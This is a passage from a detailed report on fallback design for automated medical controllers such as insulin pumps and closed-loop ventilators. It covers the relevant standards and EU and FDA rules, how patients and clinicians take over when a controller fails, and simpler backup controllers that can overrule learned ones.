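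The IEC makes the same distinction. A ventilator that measures airway pressure and adjusts its own output to hold that pressure falls outside IEC 60601-1-10. The part of INTELLiVENT-ASV that uses SpO2 to set FiO2 falls within the standard because it controls a measurement taken from the patient. A closed-loop ventilator must therefore meet both IEC 60601-1-10, for the automatic control of the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the ventilator standard, for the machine that delivers the breaths.

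ISO 80601-2-12 requires a backup power source and an alarm when the main supply fails. It also requires control and protection to be independent enough that one fault cannot disable both a ventilation function and the monitor or safety device meant to catch its failure. If a single pressure sensor both controlled the breaths and triggered the high-pressure alarm, a falsely low reading would make the ventilator push harder and keep the alarm silent.

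The instructions must also warn staff to keep another means of ventilation within reach, such as a self-inflating bag. The last fallback in the ventilator standard is therefore staff ventilating the patient with a separate device. Like IEC 60601-1-10, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### The EU device regulation

The Medical Device Regulation binds anyone who sells a device in the European Union. Its general safety requirements do not mention closed-loop control, as the Johner Institute points out, but requirement 17.1 in Annex I covers devices that contain software. It requires the manufacturer to use appropriate means to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible consequent risks or impairment of performance" in the event of a single fault condition.

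The wording on performance matters for a device whose patient needs continuous treatment. The 780G suspends insulin delivery when it detects an internal fault, which guards against an overdose but leaves the pump with no performance at all. Stopping is easy to defend if the pump can no longer control how much insulin it gives, but it would be much harder to defend if only the glucose sensor had failed, because the pump could still deliver insulin at a preset rate.

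Requirement 21.2 in the same annex requires devices that deliver energy or substances to be able to prevent or indicate a dangerously wrong amount. An alarm for a blocked tube may therefore satisfy the rule even though the pump can't restore insulin delivery. The rule sets no time limit for the alarm, which on the 780G can take hours.

Safety engineering based on single faults can also miss ordinary combinations of problems. For example, a glucose sensor may fail when the preset rate is out of date and the user sleeps through the alarm. Only the first of these problems is a component failure. Requirement 17.1 does not clearly cover this case. The FDA's guidance comes closer because, under it, manufacturers should consider how faults interact and how users behave.

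Rule 22 of the regulation's classification rules puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest-risk class, if they treat a patient and have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. The Johner Institute argues that it would be absurd to put ordinary ventilators and dialysis machines in class III, and thinks the rule is meant for devices that control a patient's physiology. On that reading, the rule still covers automated insulin delivery and automatic control of oxygen or anaesthetic depth.

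### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to a narrower group of controllers. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, so a learned controller would normally qualify, but one that only follows rules written by engineers may not. A medical device that is an AI system, or that uses one as a safety component, counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Class III devices and many in lower classes need this assessment.

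Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Manufacturers can achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they are free to choose another method.

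The Act also requires deployers, the organisations or people who use a high-risk system professionally, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A hospital would have to do this for a learned ventilator controller. Someone who wears an insulin pump at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The manufacturer's duties still apply, but the Act does not require anyone to make sure that a trained person is watching the pump at night.

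As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current text before relying on either date.

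### Would a "stop" button meet the duty?

A paralysed patient might be on a ventilator with a learned controller that sets oxygen and minute volume. A nurse sees the controller making changes that don't fit the patient's condition and presses "stop". In one design, the button ends ventilation and opens the valves to room air. In another, it ends only automatic control, and the ventilator continues on the last settings, which the nurse can change.

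The first design is plausible because engineers sometimes use "safe" for a state without treatment. *The novel Mechanical Ventilator Milano for the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a ventilator whose separate supervisory software switches ventilation off if pressure stays above the maximum for too long. The software also moves the valves to what the designers call the safe position, but a paralysed patient would then get no breaths.

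| Rule | Legal force | "Stop" ends ventilation | "Stop" ends only automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary | Not a fallback mode, because the nurse stopped it; the risk analysis still has to justify it | Same status, but much easier to justify |
| FDA guidance | Advice | Departs from its example of continued treatment | Close to its example, if the screen gives the nurse enough information |
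| Medical Device Regulation, 17.1 | Binding | Probably fails if the controller was faulty and breaths could have continued | Probably passes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | A halt, but not in a safe state for this patient | Probably passes, if the last settings are safe |

Article 14 can suit this patient because it requires a way to halt the AI system, here the controller, but does not require the ventilator to stop too. Ending ventilation would not satisfy the article just because it is a halt, since the word "safe" would then add little.

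A fallback sometimes has to stop treatment. If an insulin pump's motor is delivering too much, switching off the controller will not help, and the user has to stop delivery and get insulin another way. If the controller is wrong but the pump works, the user should switch off the controller and keep the insulin flowing. Unless the pump can detect which part has failed, it needs a separate control for each action, and the user has to know which one to press.

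A safe state also stays safe for only a limited time, and none of these rules sets that limit. A stopped pump may be safe while its user is awake with a syringe to hand, but not if the user then sleeps through the night. The FDA's advice to allow for the user's reaction time comes closest to setting a limit, because it ties the fallback to how soon someone can restore proper treatment.

### What the FDA says about machine learning

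The FDA says its 2023 guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and tells manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency. It does ask makers of learned controllers to describe the model, how they trained it and how they split the data between training and testing. They should also show that the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. None of this covers whether a learned controller needs a different fallback from other controllers.

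Two later FDA documents cover AI in medical devices more generally. Guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can have future changes to AI software authorised in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, including its design, testing and monitoring after sale. Both are non-binding, and neither is a standard for closed-loop fallback.

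Advance approval of changes matters for fallback because retraining a controller can make its existing fallback less suitable. For example, an update might make an oxygen controller apply larger, faster corrections. If the device holds its last setting when the sensor fails, that setting will then be extreme more often, even though the fallback is unchanged. A sensible change plan would therefore require the manufacturer to retest the fallback after each retraining.

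## Can the patient or clinician who takes over do the job?

Hospital staff can usually take over from a failed controller, because they already set ventilators and infusions by hand for other patients. People at home are less well prepared. In tests in Leipzig, adolescents with diabetes and parents of younger children typically named only four or five of ten steps for preventing ketoacidosis, and fewer than half of the homes checked had usable ketone strips. Pump users handled an insulin pen about as well as people who injected every day, so it isn't clear that automation is the cause. A fault that stopped many ventilators at once could overwhelm even a skilled team, because each patient would need their own attendant.

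### What the job involves

If an insulin pump has only lost its sensor, it still delivers background insulin, but the user has to measure glucose with a fingerstick, count the carbohydrate in each meal and request the right dose. The treatment for low glucose also changes. In its guide for school nurses, MiniMed recommends 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate for a mild low in manual mode, but 5 to 10 grams in automated mode, because the controller has already cut the insulin. A parent who gives the usual two glucose tablets after the pump has left automated mode may be giving too little.

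Taking over is harder if insulin may not be reaching the body. MiniMed advises a ketone test when glucose is above 250 mg/dL. If the test is positive, the student or a helper should inject a correction dose with a pen or syringe, replace the infusion set, reservoir and insulin, and check glucose every one to two hours.

Someone also has to work out the dose. For the user in the 2 a.m. example, now at 270 mg/dL and aiming for 120:

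Usual correction: (270 − 120) ÷ 50 = 3 units

German guidelines recommend doubling the usual correction when ketones are high, so a 3-unit correction becomes 6 units. If the pump has died, the user has lost the pump's dose calculator and perhaps its record of recent insulin, and may have to calculate the dose while vomiting. If the pump will be out of action for a day, the user also needs long-acting insulin to replace the background dose, which at 0.9 units an hour is about 22 units.

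In intensive care, staff check the patient, the tubing and the sensor, and then choose the settings that the controller had been choosing. Suppose a blood test shows carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg in a patient on 7 litres a minute, and the team wants 45. Carbon dioxide falls roughly in proportion as ventilation rises:

New minute volume: 7 × 60 ÷ 45 = 9.3 litres a minute

At 500 ml per breath, that is about 19 breaths a minute. Healthy lungs could cope with this rate, but Hamilton's formula gives a limit of about 16 for a typical patient with COPD. ASV still enforces that limit if only the outer controllers have failed. In a conventional mode, the clinician has to remember the limit and repeat the blood test once the patient has settled on the new setting.

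An anaesthetist who loses the depth reading has to judge depth from heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, tears and movement. Heart drugs can hide the first two signs, and a muscle relaxant abolishes movement. The anaesthetist then sets the infusion. For a 70 kg patient who needs 6 mg/kg an hour:

70 × 6 = 420 mg an hour, or 42 ml an hour of propofol at 10 mg/ml

Propofol also comes at 20 mg/ml, so anyone who sets 42 ml an hour without checking the syringe could double the dose.

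### Who does the work at home

An adult with diabetes usually takes over from their own pump. For a child, parents, school staff and occasional carers share the job, and at night it nearly always falls to a parent. Some parents expect children to do part of the job early. *November 11, 2024, T1DX‐QI Learning Session, Journal of Diabetes Abstracts* includes a survey of 74 caregivers and young people with diabetes, in which 20% thought a six-year-old should check their own blood sugar without supervision.

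MiniMed recommends that every student using a 780G have signed orders from their clinician that include a backup plan. The plan should provide for rapid-acting insulin in pens or syringes, with doses for meals and high glucose, and long-acting insulin if a long stay at school requires it. MiniMed also tells nurses to call the parent or the company's support line when in doubt, so a parent stays on call during the school day as well as at night.

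Remote monitoring lets a parent see a child's glucose from work. One parent quoted in *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, a survey of people who built their own automated systems, valued it because it let their son stay with friends. But if a parent sees glucose climbing to 300 mg/dL because of a blocked tube, someone with the child has to replace the tube, perhaps with the parent on the phone.

The person who takes over from an insulin pump's automatic control may never have used the pump. Turner, Bowen and Moxham-Bettridge (2025), in *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*, reviewed the MiniMed 770G from the perspectives of five kinds of user, from the trained owner to a bystander in an emergency. For suspending insulin, they found 18 points where the design followed good practice and 9 where it did not. The command is inside a menu, where an occasional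 carer or bystander may struggle to find it, and the back button does not work on every screen. Turner and colleagues relied on expert judgement, using the manuals and a digital copy of the pump, so they can't say how many real bystanders would fail to suspend insulin.

Older users may also need someone else to take over. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, a 2026 position statement from the European and American diabetes associations, calls for more data on pump use by older people who have cognitive problems and could not cope with a malfunction.

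### How families did when someone tested them

The best evidence on takeover at home comes from Eisenhofer, Neininger and colleagues (2026), in *Ketosis Home Management in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes in Germany*. They recruited 61 adolescents with type 1 diabetes and 79 caregivers of other children, some of whom used pumps and some pens. A pharmacist took each participant through a case of threatened ketoacidosis, asked what they would do, and compared their answers with ten steps from treatment guidelines.

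| | Adolescents | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps named, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 5 |
| Never test for ketones | 33% | 11% |
| Did not mention seeking medical help | 67% | 46% |
| Pump users who would switch to a pen or syringe | 7 of 25 | 14 of 46 |
| Pump users who would check for a malfunction | 3 of 25 | 22 of 46 |

Fifty of the 71 pump users did not mention switching to a pen or syringe. If a blocked tube had caused the ketones, they would probably have taken the next dose through the same tube.

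The pharmacist then asked participants to demonstrate their skills. They made at least one error in 107 of 109 demonstrations of a urine ketone test and in 83 of 85 demonstrations of an insulin pen. Some of these errors could have produced a false negative ketone test or left the patient with too little insulin, but the counts also include people who made one small slip and would still have got most of the dose.

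Participants had rated their own competence as good to very good, and most had little desire for more training. A clinic that offers refresher courses only on request would therefore miss many of the people who need them.

### Does automation erode skill and awareness?

The FDA warns manufacturers that automation can leave people less able to make and carry out decisions the device has been making (skill degradation), or less aware of the state of the patient or device (loss of situational awareness). These can occur separately, so a highly skilled nurse may not know that the controller has been raising a patient's oxygen all night. The FDA also describes complacency, in which people check a trusted device less often, and automation bias, in which they believe its information without verifying it.

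Much of the research behind these ideas comes from aviation and applies only loosely to medical devices. Airline pilots regularly rehearse failures in simulators, but a pump user may never have rehearsed one.

For insulin pumps, the evidence that automation erodes skill is mostly opinion and users' own accounts. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, clinicians in England worried that users would lose the skills they need for daily injections. One physician pictured a user having to "revert perhaps to older technology or to no technology". *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites reports of users who forgot key tasks or got worse at counting carbohydrate, and of others who felt anxious about managing their glucose themselves again. Neither source measures how much skill people lose.

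Two measured comparisons are more reassuring. In the first, by Eisenhofer and colleagues, 20 pump users who would switch to a pen in an emergency made a median of two errors with it, the same as 65 people who used a pen every day. But most pump users in the study had not thought of switching, so these 20 may have been better prepared than the rest. The study also did not separate automated pumps from ordinary ones.

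Brown and colleagues' randomised trial is a rough test of whether automation erodes skill. After six months of automation, the people who stopped using Control-IQ fell only to about the time in range they had before it. If they had become much worse at dosing for meals and correcting highs, their time in range should have dropped well below that level. The trial could still have missed a small loss of skill, because they kept a simpler controller and had help from staff. Skill might also decline more over ten years of automation than over six months.

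Hospital evidence is similarly indirect. The staff in Botta and colleagues' study set the ventilator by hand as well as the controller they were used to, so they had evidently kept the skill. But they knew in advance when they would be setting it, so the study did not test their awareness. A better test would stop the controller without warning in a simulator and compare staff who had been watching it with staff who had been setting the ventilator by hand.

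Some pump users may never have learned the manual skills. The American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026 no longer recommend that people try other treatments before they start automated delivery, according to ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025). That removes a barrier to a treatment that works, but someone could now go from diagnosis to an automated pump with very little practice at injecting. According to the European and American position statement, automation lowers the understanding people need, but "this only holds true if the technology always works perfectly".

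Clinics have little research to guide what they teach. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025) note in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use* that most guidance on training reflects clinicians' opinions more than users' experience. Some users keep in practice with manual control without being told to, such as those interviewed by Hjortdahl and colleagues who chose manual mode for exercise.

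### The case for accepting some loss of skill

Automation can be worth having even if it weakens some skills, because many people had poor glucose control without it. *Standards of Care to Practice* (Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien, 2026) reports that fewer than 25% of people with type 1 diabetes meet the recommended HbA1c targets and fewer than 30% use the recommended insulin delivery technology. Cost and access also keep people from their targets, so these figures don't measure skill alone.

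A rough calculation suggests that users would have to lose a lot of manual skill before the loss outweighed the benefit of automation. By the earlier estimate from the Control-IQ trial, each hour of automation adds about five minutes in range, so someone who spends 94% of the day in automated mode gains about 113 minutes a day. If lost skill reduced their time in range by five minutes for every hour in manual mode, they would lose about 7 minutes over the 1.4 hours a day they spend in that mode.

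Automation clearly improves glucose control on an ordinary day, but time in the target glucose range is a poor guide to rare emergencies. A user who doesn't recognise a failed infusion set can develop ketoacidosis in one night, even if their time in range is usually high.

Relief from constant work also matters. One adult in *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* built an automated system to "decrease the demands of living with diabetes every day, around the clock". *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* cites a pooled analysis in which automated delivery slightly reduced users' distress about diabetes, by 0.16 standard deviations. In another pooled analysis, observational studies found a moderate drop of 0.48 in caregivers' distress, although families who choose automation may differ from those who don't.

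The FDA expects controllers in hospitals to handle simple readjustments so that staff can concentrate on other care. This is plausible for the ARDS patients who needed about 15 fewer manual changes in two days. It is less convincing for Botta and colleagues' patients, because automatic ventilation produced several extra alarms for each manual adjustment it saved.

### How many people have a backup plan?

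A 2024 guideline for UK hospitals, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, advises everyone on a pump to keep a supply of the insulin pens they used before it. Manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours, so the pens have to cover about a day. But someone who started on a pump soon after diagnosis may have no old pens, and needs a prescription for new ones and practice using them.

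Many pump users don't have a complete backup plan. In another project from the T1DX-QI session, 47% of 89 pump patients had no documented backup plan, and only 33% had a plan, insulin and supplies. Eisenhofer and colleagues found usable insulin cartridges in 78% of the homes they asked about, but usable ketone strips in only 43%. The strips had been open for more than six months in 22% of homes and had expired in 12%, and 14% of homes had none.

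Spare insulin also costs money. In the same collection of abstracts, a Colorado survey of 146 young people and parents found that 23% had run out of insulin in the past year before they could get a refill, so these families could hardly keep a spare pen.

Written plans may help. Thirty participants in the German study used their clinic's ketone plan during the test and named a median of five of the ten steps, compared with four among the rest. Five is still a poor score, and the plan may not explain the difference, since people who consult one may be more careful anyway.

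In the T1DX-QI abstracts, Petrie and Fogel describe a larger improvement at a Chicago children's hospital. The hospital prepared a printed teaching sheet to prevent emergency visits and admissions among pump users who had not acted in time at home. Admissions fell from an average of six a month to two. But the fall began when the team announced the project, possibly before families had seen the sheet. Petrie and Fogel suspect that staff started talking to patients about pump failure more often. Chance could also account for part of the change, because the numbers were small, with about 42 admissions in the seven months before and 18 in the nine months after.

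### When many devices stop together

A backup plan for one pump relies on the manufacturer, the clinic and the pharmacy being free to help, but a fault shared by many pumps can overload all three. In 2024, Tandem recalled a phone app that drained the batteries of its insulin pumps, which could leave a pump without power to deliver insulin.

A larger case followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice, some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category. Tandem asked customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to users of all the others.

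The takeover task here was very easy, since the user only had to clear an alarm and resume insulin. The injuries suggest that even an easy takeover can still fail if the alarm keeps returning or the user is asleep. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* reports that ketones take 4 to 6 hours to develop after a pump stops, which is less than a night's sleep. Newsroom America does not give the number of pumps in use, which is needed to calculate the risk to each user.

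A recall also reaches everyone who uses the pump in the same week. If a clinic had 300 patients on one model, and only 33% had a plan, insulin and supplies, about 200 families would lack at least one of these when the recall letter arrived. Replacing a pump, which usually takes 24 hours, would probably take longer too.

In a hospital, the effect of a shared fault depends mainly on whether the ventilators keep delivering breaths. Take a 20-bed intensive care unit with ten nurses, where every patient is on automatic ventilation. A faulty update freezes all the controllers, but the ventilators continue on their last settings. The manual adjustment counts from the three small ventilator studies give a range for the work that follows, if each adjustment takes three minutes (an assumed figure):

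| Patients like those in | Adjustments per patient per hour | Adjustments per hour, 20 patients | Staff time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARDS study | 0.35 | 7 | 21 minutes |
| Botta and colleagues' study (FiO2 and PEEP only) | 0.7 | 14 | 42 minutes |
| The brain injury study | 1.0 | 20 | 60 minutes |

Ten nurses have 600 minutes in each hour, so even the highest figure is only a tenth of their time. The extra work is smaller still, at roughly 5 to 18 adjustments an hour, because staff already make some changes under automatic control. The ARDS figure is based on a median, so a few unstable patients could push the real total well above it.

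The first half hour would be much harder than these averages suggest, because every patient needs checking at once. If each check takes ten minutes, 20 patients need 200 minutes of work. Ten nurses who can all set a ventilator would finish in 20 minutes, but if only two people on the night shift are confident with the settings, they would need 100 minutes. Blood tests could add further delay. With one analyser and two minutes per sample, the twentieth result would arrive after 40 minutes. Most stable patients could wait that long on their last settings, so the team's main job is to find the few who can't.

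If the same update stopped the ventilators themselves, staff would need to squeeze 20 bags at once. Ten nurses could keep ten patients alive, and the other ten would have to breathe as best they could until more people arrived. Manufacturers have recalled ventilators because they could shut down, so the risk isn't purely hypothetical, although a random fault in a single machine is far easier to manage than one that stops them all in the same minute. Installing an update on two ventilators first, and on the rest some days later, would limit the immediate need to two people.

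## Does a learned or fully automatic controller make stopping harder?

Fully automatic insulin delivery probably makes stopping harder, because users suddenly have to dose for meals the controller had been covering. Machine learning by itself seems to matter less. Some fully automatic systems don't use it, and most stops happen because a sensor, tube or connection fails, which happens in the same way whatever software calculates the dose. There is little direct evidence, because trials of learned controllers have mainly measured glucose while the controller was running. A simpler backup controller can block some bad doses, but it needs the same sensor.

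### Where machine learning has reached patients

Most controllers in use today follow rules or mathematical models that engineers wrote. According to Medtronic's technical guide, the MiniMed 780G sets background insulin with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The controller adds up three terms, based on how far glucose is from its target, how far and how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing.

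A neural network calculates the dose using many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match examples. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, from the University of Virginia School of Medicine, describes the university's early trial of such a network in 15 adults with type 1 diabetes. The network kept glucose in range for almost as long as an existing advanced controller did and needed much less computing power.

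In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025), six adults spent a week using a smaller neural network, part of the AIDANET system, and a week on their usual treatment. Their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time with the network and 63.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so few people. A larger study, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, followed 34 adolescents and adults for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL on AIDANET and 177.9 mg/dL on their usual automated pumps. Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that neural-network insulin systems were in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval, by October 2026.

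Outside insulin delivery, learned controllers have mostly been tested in simulators and on old patient records. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning, in which software tries many choices and keeps those that score best, to ventilator settings, sedatives and blood-pressure drugs. They usually train the software on simulated patients or on the records of past intensive care patients, and estimate how those patients would have done if it had chosen their treatment. The controller never treated the patients in the records, so the records can't show what happens when it stops.

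Some proposed controllers would keep learning during use. In *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, de Farias and Bessa (2022) describe an insulin controller whose network adapts to each patient, and analyse its stability mathematically to rule out corrections that grow out of control. That analysis applies only while the loop is closed, so it does not cover what happens after the sensor fails.

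### Automatic meals without machine learning

Fully automatic insulin delivery needs no meal entries. Most automated pumps on the market still rely on the user to announce meals, and they control glucose poorly if the user forgets. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults on CamAPS FX ate a standard meal without a bolus. Although the controller worked throughout the eight-hour session, they spent 40% of it in the target glucose range on standard insulin and 49% on the ultra-rapid version.

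The open-source OpenAPS algorithm can handle unannounced meals. When glucose rises unexpectedly, it gives a series of small boluses and cuts the background rate to compensate, so that more of the insulin acts early. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) points out that the algorithm does this without machine learning. As of January 2026, no commercial system was cleared for use without meal announcements.

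CLOSE-IT, the longest trial of such a system that Lal and colleagues describe, tested OpenAPS on an Android phone in adults aged 18 to 70. Everyone announced meals for 12 weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned participants to stop or continue for another 12. In the preliminary results, those who stopped spent 66% of the time in range, against 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, about half an hour a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, for whom automatic meal dosing should be easier.

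MiniMed is developing a controller called Vivera. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a trial in which 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing them when they liked.

| System | Controller | Time without meal entries | Time in range without entries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPS (CLOSE-IT) | Engineered | 12 weeks | 66% | 69% with entries |
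| MiniMed Vivera | Type not stated | 3 weeks | 73.8% | 82.3% with entries |
| AIDANET, small network | Neural network | About 5 days | 67.7% | 63.3% on usual treatment |

The AIDANET figure comes from the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* and leaves out two days on which participants tried other ways of dosing for meals. Vivera users spent about two fewer hours a day with their glucose in range when they did not announce meals, but they were already unusually good at managing their diabetes. None of these results separates the effect of machine learning from that of automatic meal dosing, because the systems and participants differed too much.

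### When the controller stops during lunch

When the controller stops, someone on any of these systems must go back to estimating carbohydrate and requesting insulin for each meal. Gasca Garcia and colleagues put background insulin at 30 to 50% of a person's daily total, so even a perfect preset rate supplies at most half of what a typical user needs, and the user has to request the rest. People on ordinary automated pumps already request insulin for meals, but in the 34-person AIDANET study, meal boluses fell from 4.0 a day to none.

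The timing of the stop also matters more with a fully automatic controller. On an ordinary automated pump, the user requests the whole meal dose at the start, so the food is still covered if the sensor fails half an hour later. A fully automatic controller doses as glucose rises, and Lal and colleagues warn that a gap in readings is particularly troublesome before or during such a rise.

Suppose the user in the 2 a.m. example eats 60 g of carbohydrate at lunch, starting from 130 mg/dL. One unit covers 12 g, so the meal needs 5 units. The controller has delivered 2 of them when the sensor fails, and a fingerstick reads 190. If the user does nothing, the missing 3 units will leave glucose 150 mg/dL too high, at about 280.

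Using the pump's dose calculator could be worse. The one in the 780G's manual mode works out a dose like this:

Dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

If active insulin is larger than the correction, the calculator leaves out both and calculates the dose from the food alone. With a target of 120 mg/dL, the correction is 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 units, less than the 2 units already active. The calculator therefore suggests 60 ÷ 12 = 5 units, but the user needs only 3. The 2 extra units would eventually lower glucose from 130 to 30 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency.

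This calculator suits people who dose before they eat, and a fully automatic pump could have a different one. That calculator would need the time the meal began and the amount of insulin the controller had already given for it. A user who understood the problem could enter only the carbohydrate not yet covered by insulin, here 36 g, but that is a lot to expect of someone who hasn't calculated a dose for months.

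Users of a fully automatic system could get little practice at dosing for meals by hand. People on the 780G spend about 6% of their time outside automated mode. If a fully automatic system were off equally often, someone who eats four times a day would dose by hand fewer than twice a week, compared with 28 times on an ordinary automated pump. Lal and colleagues observe that users often forget to tell the system about exercise or illness, particularly when they have to do so less often than they eat, and manual meal doses would become similarly infrequent.

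The claim that users would get worse at giving these doses is still an inference. The trials show that users no longer have to do this task, but they were short, and most participants had years of experience. The earlier evidence against a large loss of skill is much less reassuring here because it came from Control-IQ users, who had kept dosing for meals throughout.

New users might never learn the task. Vivera starts automated mode from the user's total daily dose, without the period in manual mode that the 780G requires. Somebody must still program the manual settings. On the 780G, the basal rate is zero until someone enters one, and the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor have no default values. If a future pump let users start without these settings, it could fall back to a basal rate of zero.

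Isaacs expects clinics to keep teaching people to recognise a failed infusion site, but to spend less of each visit on glucose and more on blood pressure and cholesterol. Clinics would do well to use some of the time saved to have people practise managing a meal in manual mode.

### Adaptation that nobody can read

A controller that adapts to its user holds information that the user may need after it stops. UVA Health's *Adding AI Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* quotes a developer as saying that a neural network lets the algorithm learn from its wearer's own data. If the network stores what it has learned in thousands of weights, nobody can read a background insulin rate or a carbohydrate ratio from them.

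Pumps on the market already have this problem, as the outdated preset rates on CamAPS FX and the Omnipod 5 show. Any claim that a neural network would make it worse is an inference. A network with fixed weights might cause less trouble than an engineered controller that adapts.

A pump with a learned controller can set a fallback rate without anyone having to interpret the controller's weights. It can use the average insulin it has delivered at each time of day, much as MiniMed pumps do now. Fully automatic delivery complicates this because the average includes insulin for food. Suppose the controller usually delivers 3 units an hour between noon and 2 p.m., of which 0.9 is background insulin. If the sensor fails on a day when the user skips lunch, two hours at the average rate would give 4.2 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 210 mg/dL. The fallback rate would have to come from nights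 and long gaps between meals, or the software would have to estimate which insulin was for food.

Replacing a broken pump also means the controller has to start learning again, unless its adapted state transfers to the new pump. Relearning could take much longer than the five-hour warm-up after a MiniMed 770G reset.

### Faults that look like ordinary doses

A learned controller shouldn't make a lost sensor signal, a flat battery or a blocked tube any harder to detect, because separate checks in the pump detect these. But a fault in the dosing rule itself is harder to detect in a learned controller. If a PID controller gives 2.2 units an hour when it should give 1.6, an engineer can put the same readings into the formula and find the error. If a neural network gives 2.2, the dose might be a mistake or a correct response to a pattern that no engineer wrote down, and the engineer can't tell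 which from the readings alone.

This is also an inference, and engineered controllers are less open than the comparison suggests. Lal and colleagues note that many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, so a clinic can't recalculate their doses either. But the manufacturer can, which helps it investigate complaints.

Detection would be harder still if the controller kept learning during use. Tests before sale cover a controller's initial weights, but after six months each user's copy could dose differently. Without specific FDA recommendations on machine learning, each manufacturer would have to work out how to check those copies.

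### A simpler controller in reserve

The main engineering answer is to let the learned controller calculate doses but give a simpler one, which engineers can test thoroughly, the power to overrule it. For insulin, the rule could work like this at every dose:

1. Check that the sensor reading is recent and plausible. If it isn't, ignore both controllers and deliver a default rate.
2. Calculate the dose with the learned controller.
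3. Calculate the largest safe dose with a fixed formula.
4. Deliver the learned dose if it is within that limit. Otherwise deliver the simpler controller's dose.
5. After several rejected doses in a row, leave the simpler controller in charge and alert the user.

A basic formula for the limit asks how much insulin would bring glucose down to 70 mg/dL:

Largest safe dose = (glucose − 70) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

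At a glucose level of 130 mg/dL, with a correction factor of 50 and 0.8 units of insulin still active, the limit is 60 ÷ 50 − 0.8 = 0.4 units. The pump would deliver a dose of 0.3 units from the learned controller and block a dose of 1 unit.

This limit delays insulin for meals. The lunch in the earlier example needs 5 units, but the formula allows only 0.4 units before glucose starts to rise. At 250 mg/dL it allows 2.8 units, but by then the insulin is late. A looser limit would cover meals better but block fewer dangerous doses, so choosing a limit is harder for designers of fully automatic systems than for designers of systems whose users announce their meals.

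Tests of the small AIDANET network give an idea of how often such a check might step in. The network needs about a 300th of the previous version's storage, so that it can run on existing pump hardware. On past data, 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. For the user in the example, that difference would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. The doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

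If the pump doses every five minutes, or 288 times a day, about three doses a day would fall outside that margin. A backup set to reject them would be tiresome if it sounded an alarm each time, but manageable if it acted silently. The comparison measured how well the network copies the original and did not test switching between them in a patient. Agreement also doesn't show that a dose is right, because the network will repeat the original's mistakes.

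The 780G already has a second, simpler controller, which stops insulin when it predicts glucose will reach a preset low within about half an hour. It works only in manual mode, so it takes over after automated mode ends and does not check the main controller's doses.

None of this helps if the sensor is wrong. Suppose it reads 130 mg/dL when glucose is 100. The formula still allows 0.4 units on top of the 0.8 already active, and the combined 1.2 units would bring glucose down to 40. If the sensor gives no reading at all, neither controller can calculate a dose, and the pump needs a default rate that is safe for this user at this hour. A learned ventilator controller would need a default oxygen setting, and a learned controller for blood-pressure drugs would need a default infusion rate, because common blood-pressure drugs given by infusion wear off within minutes.
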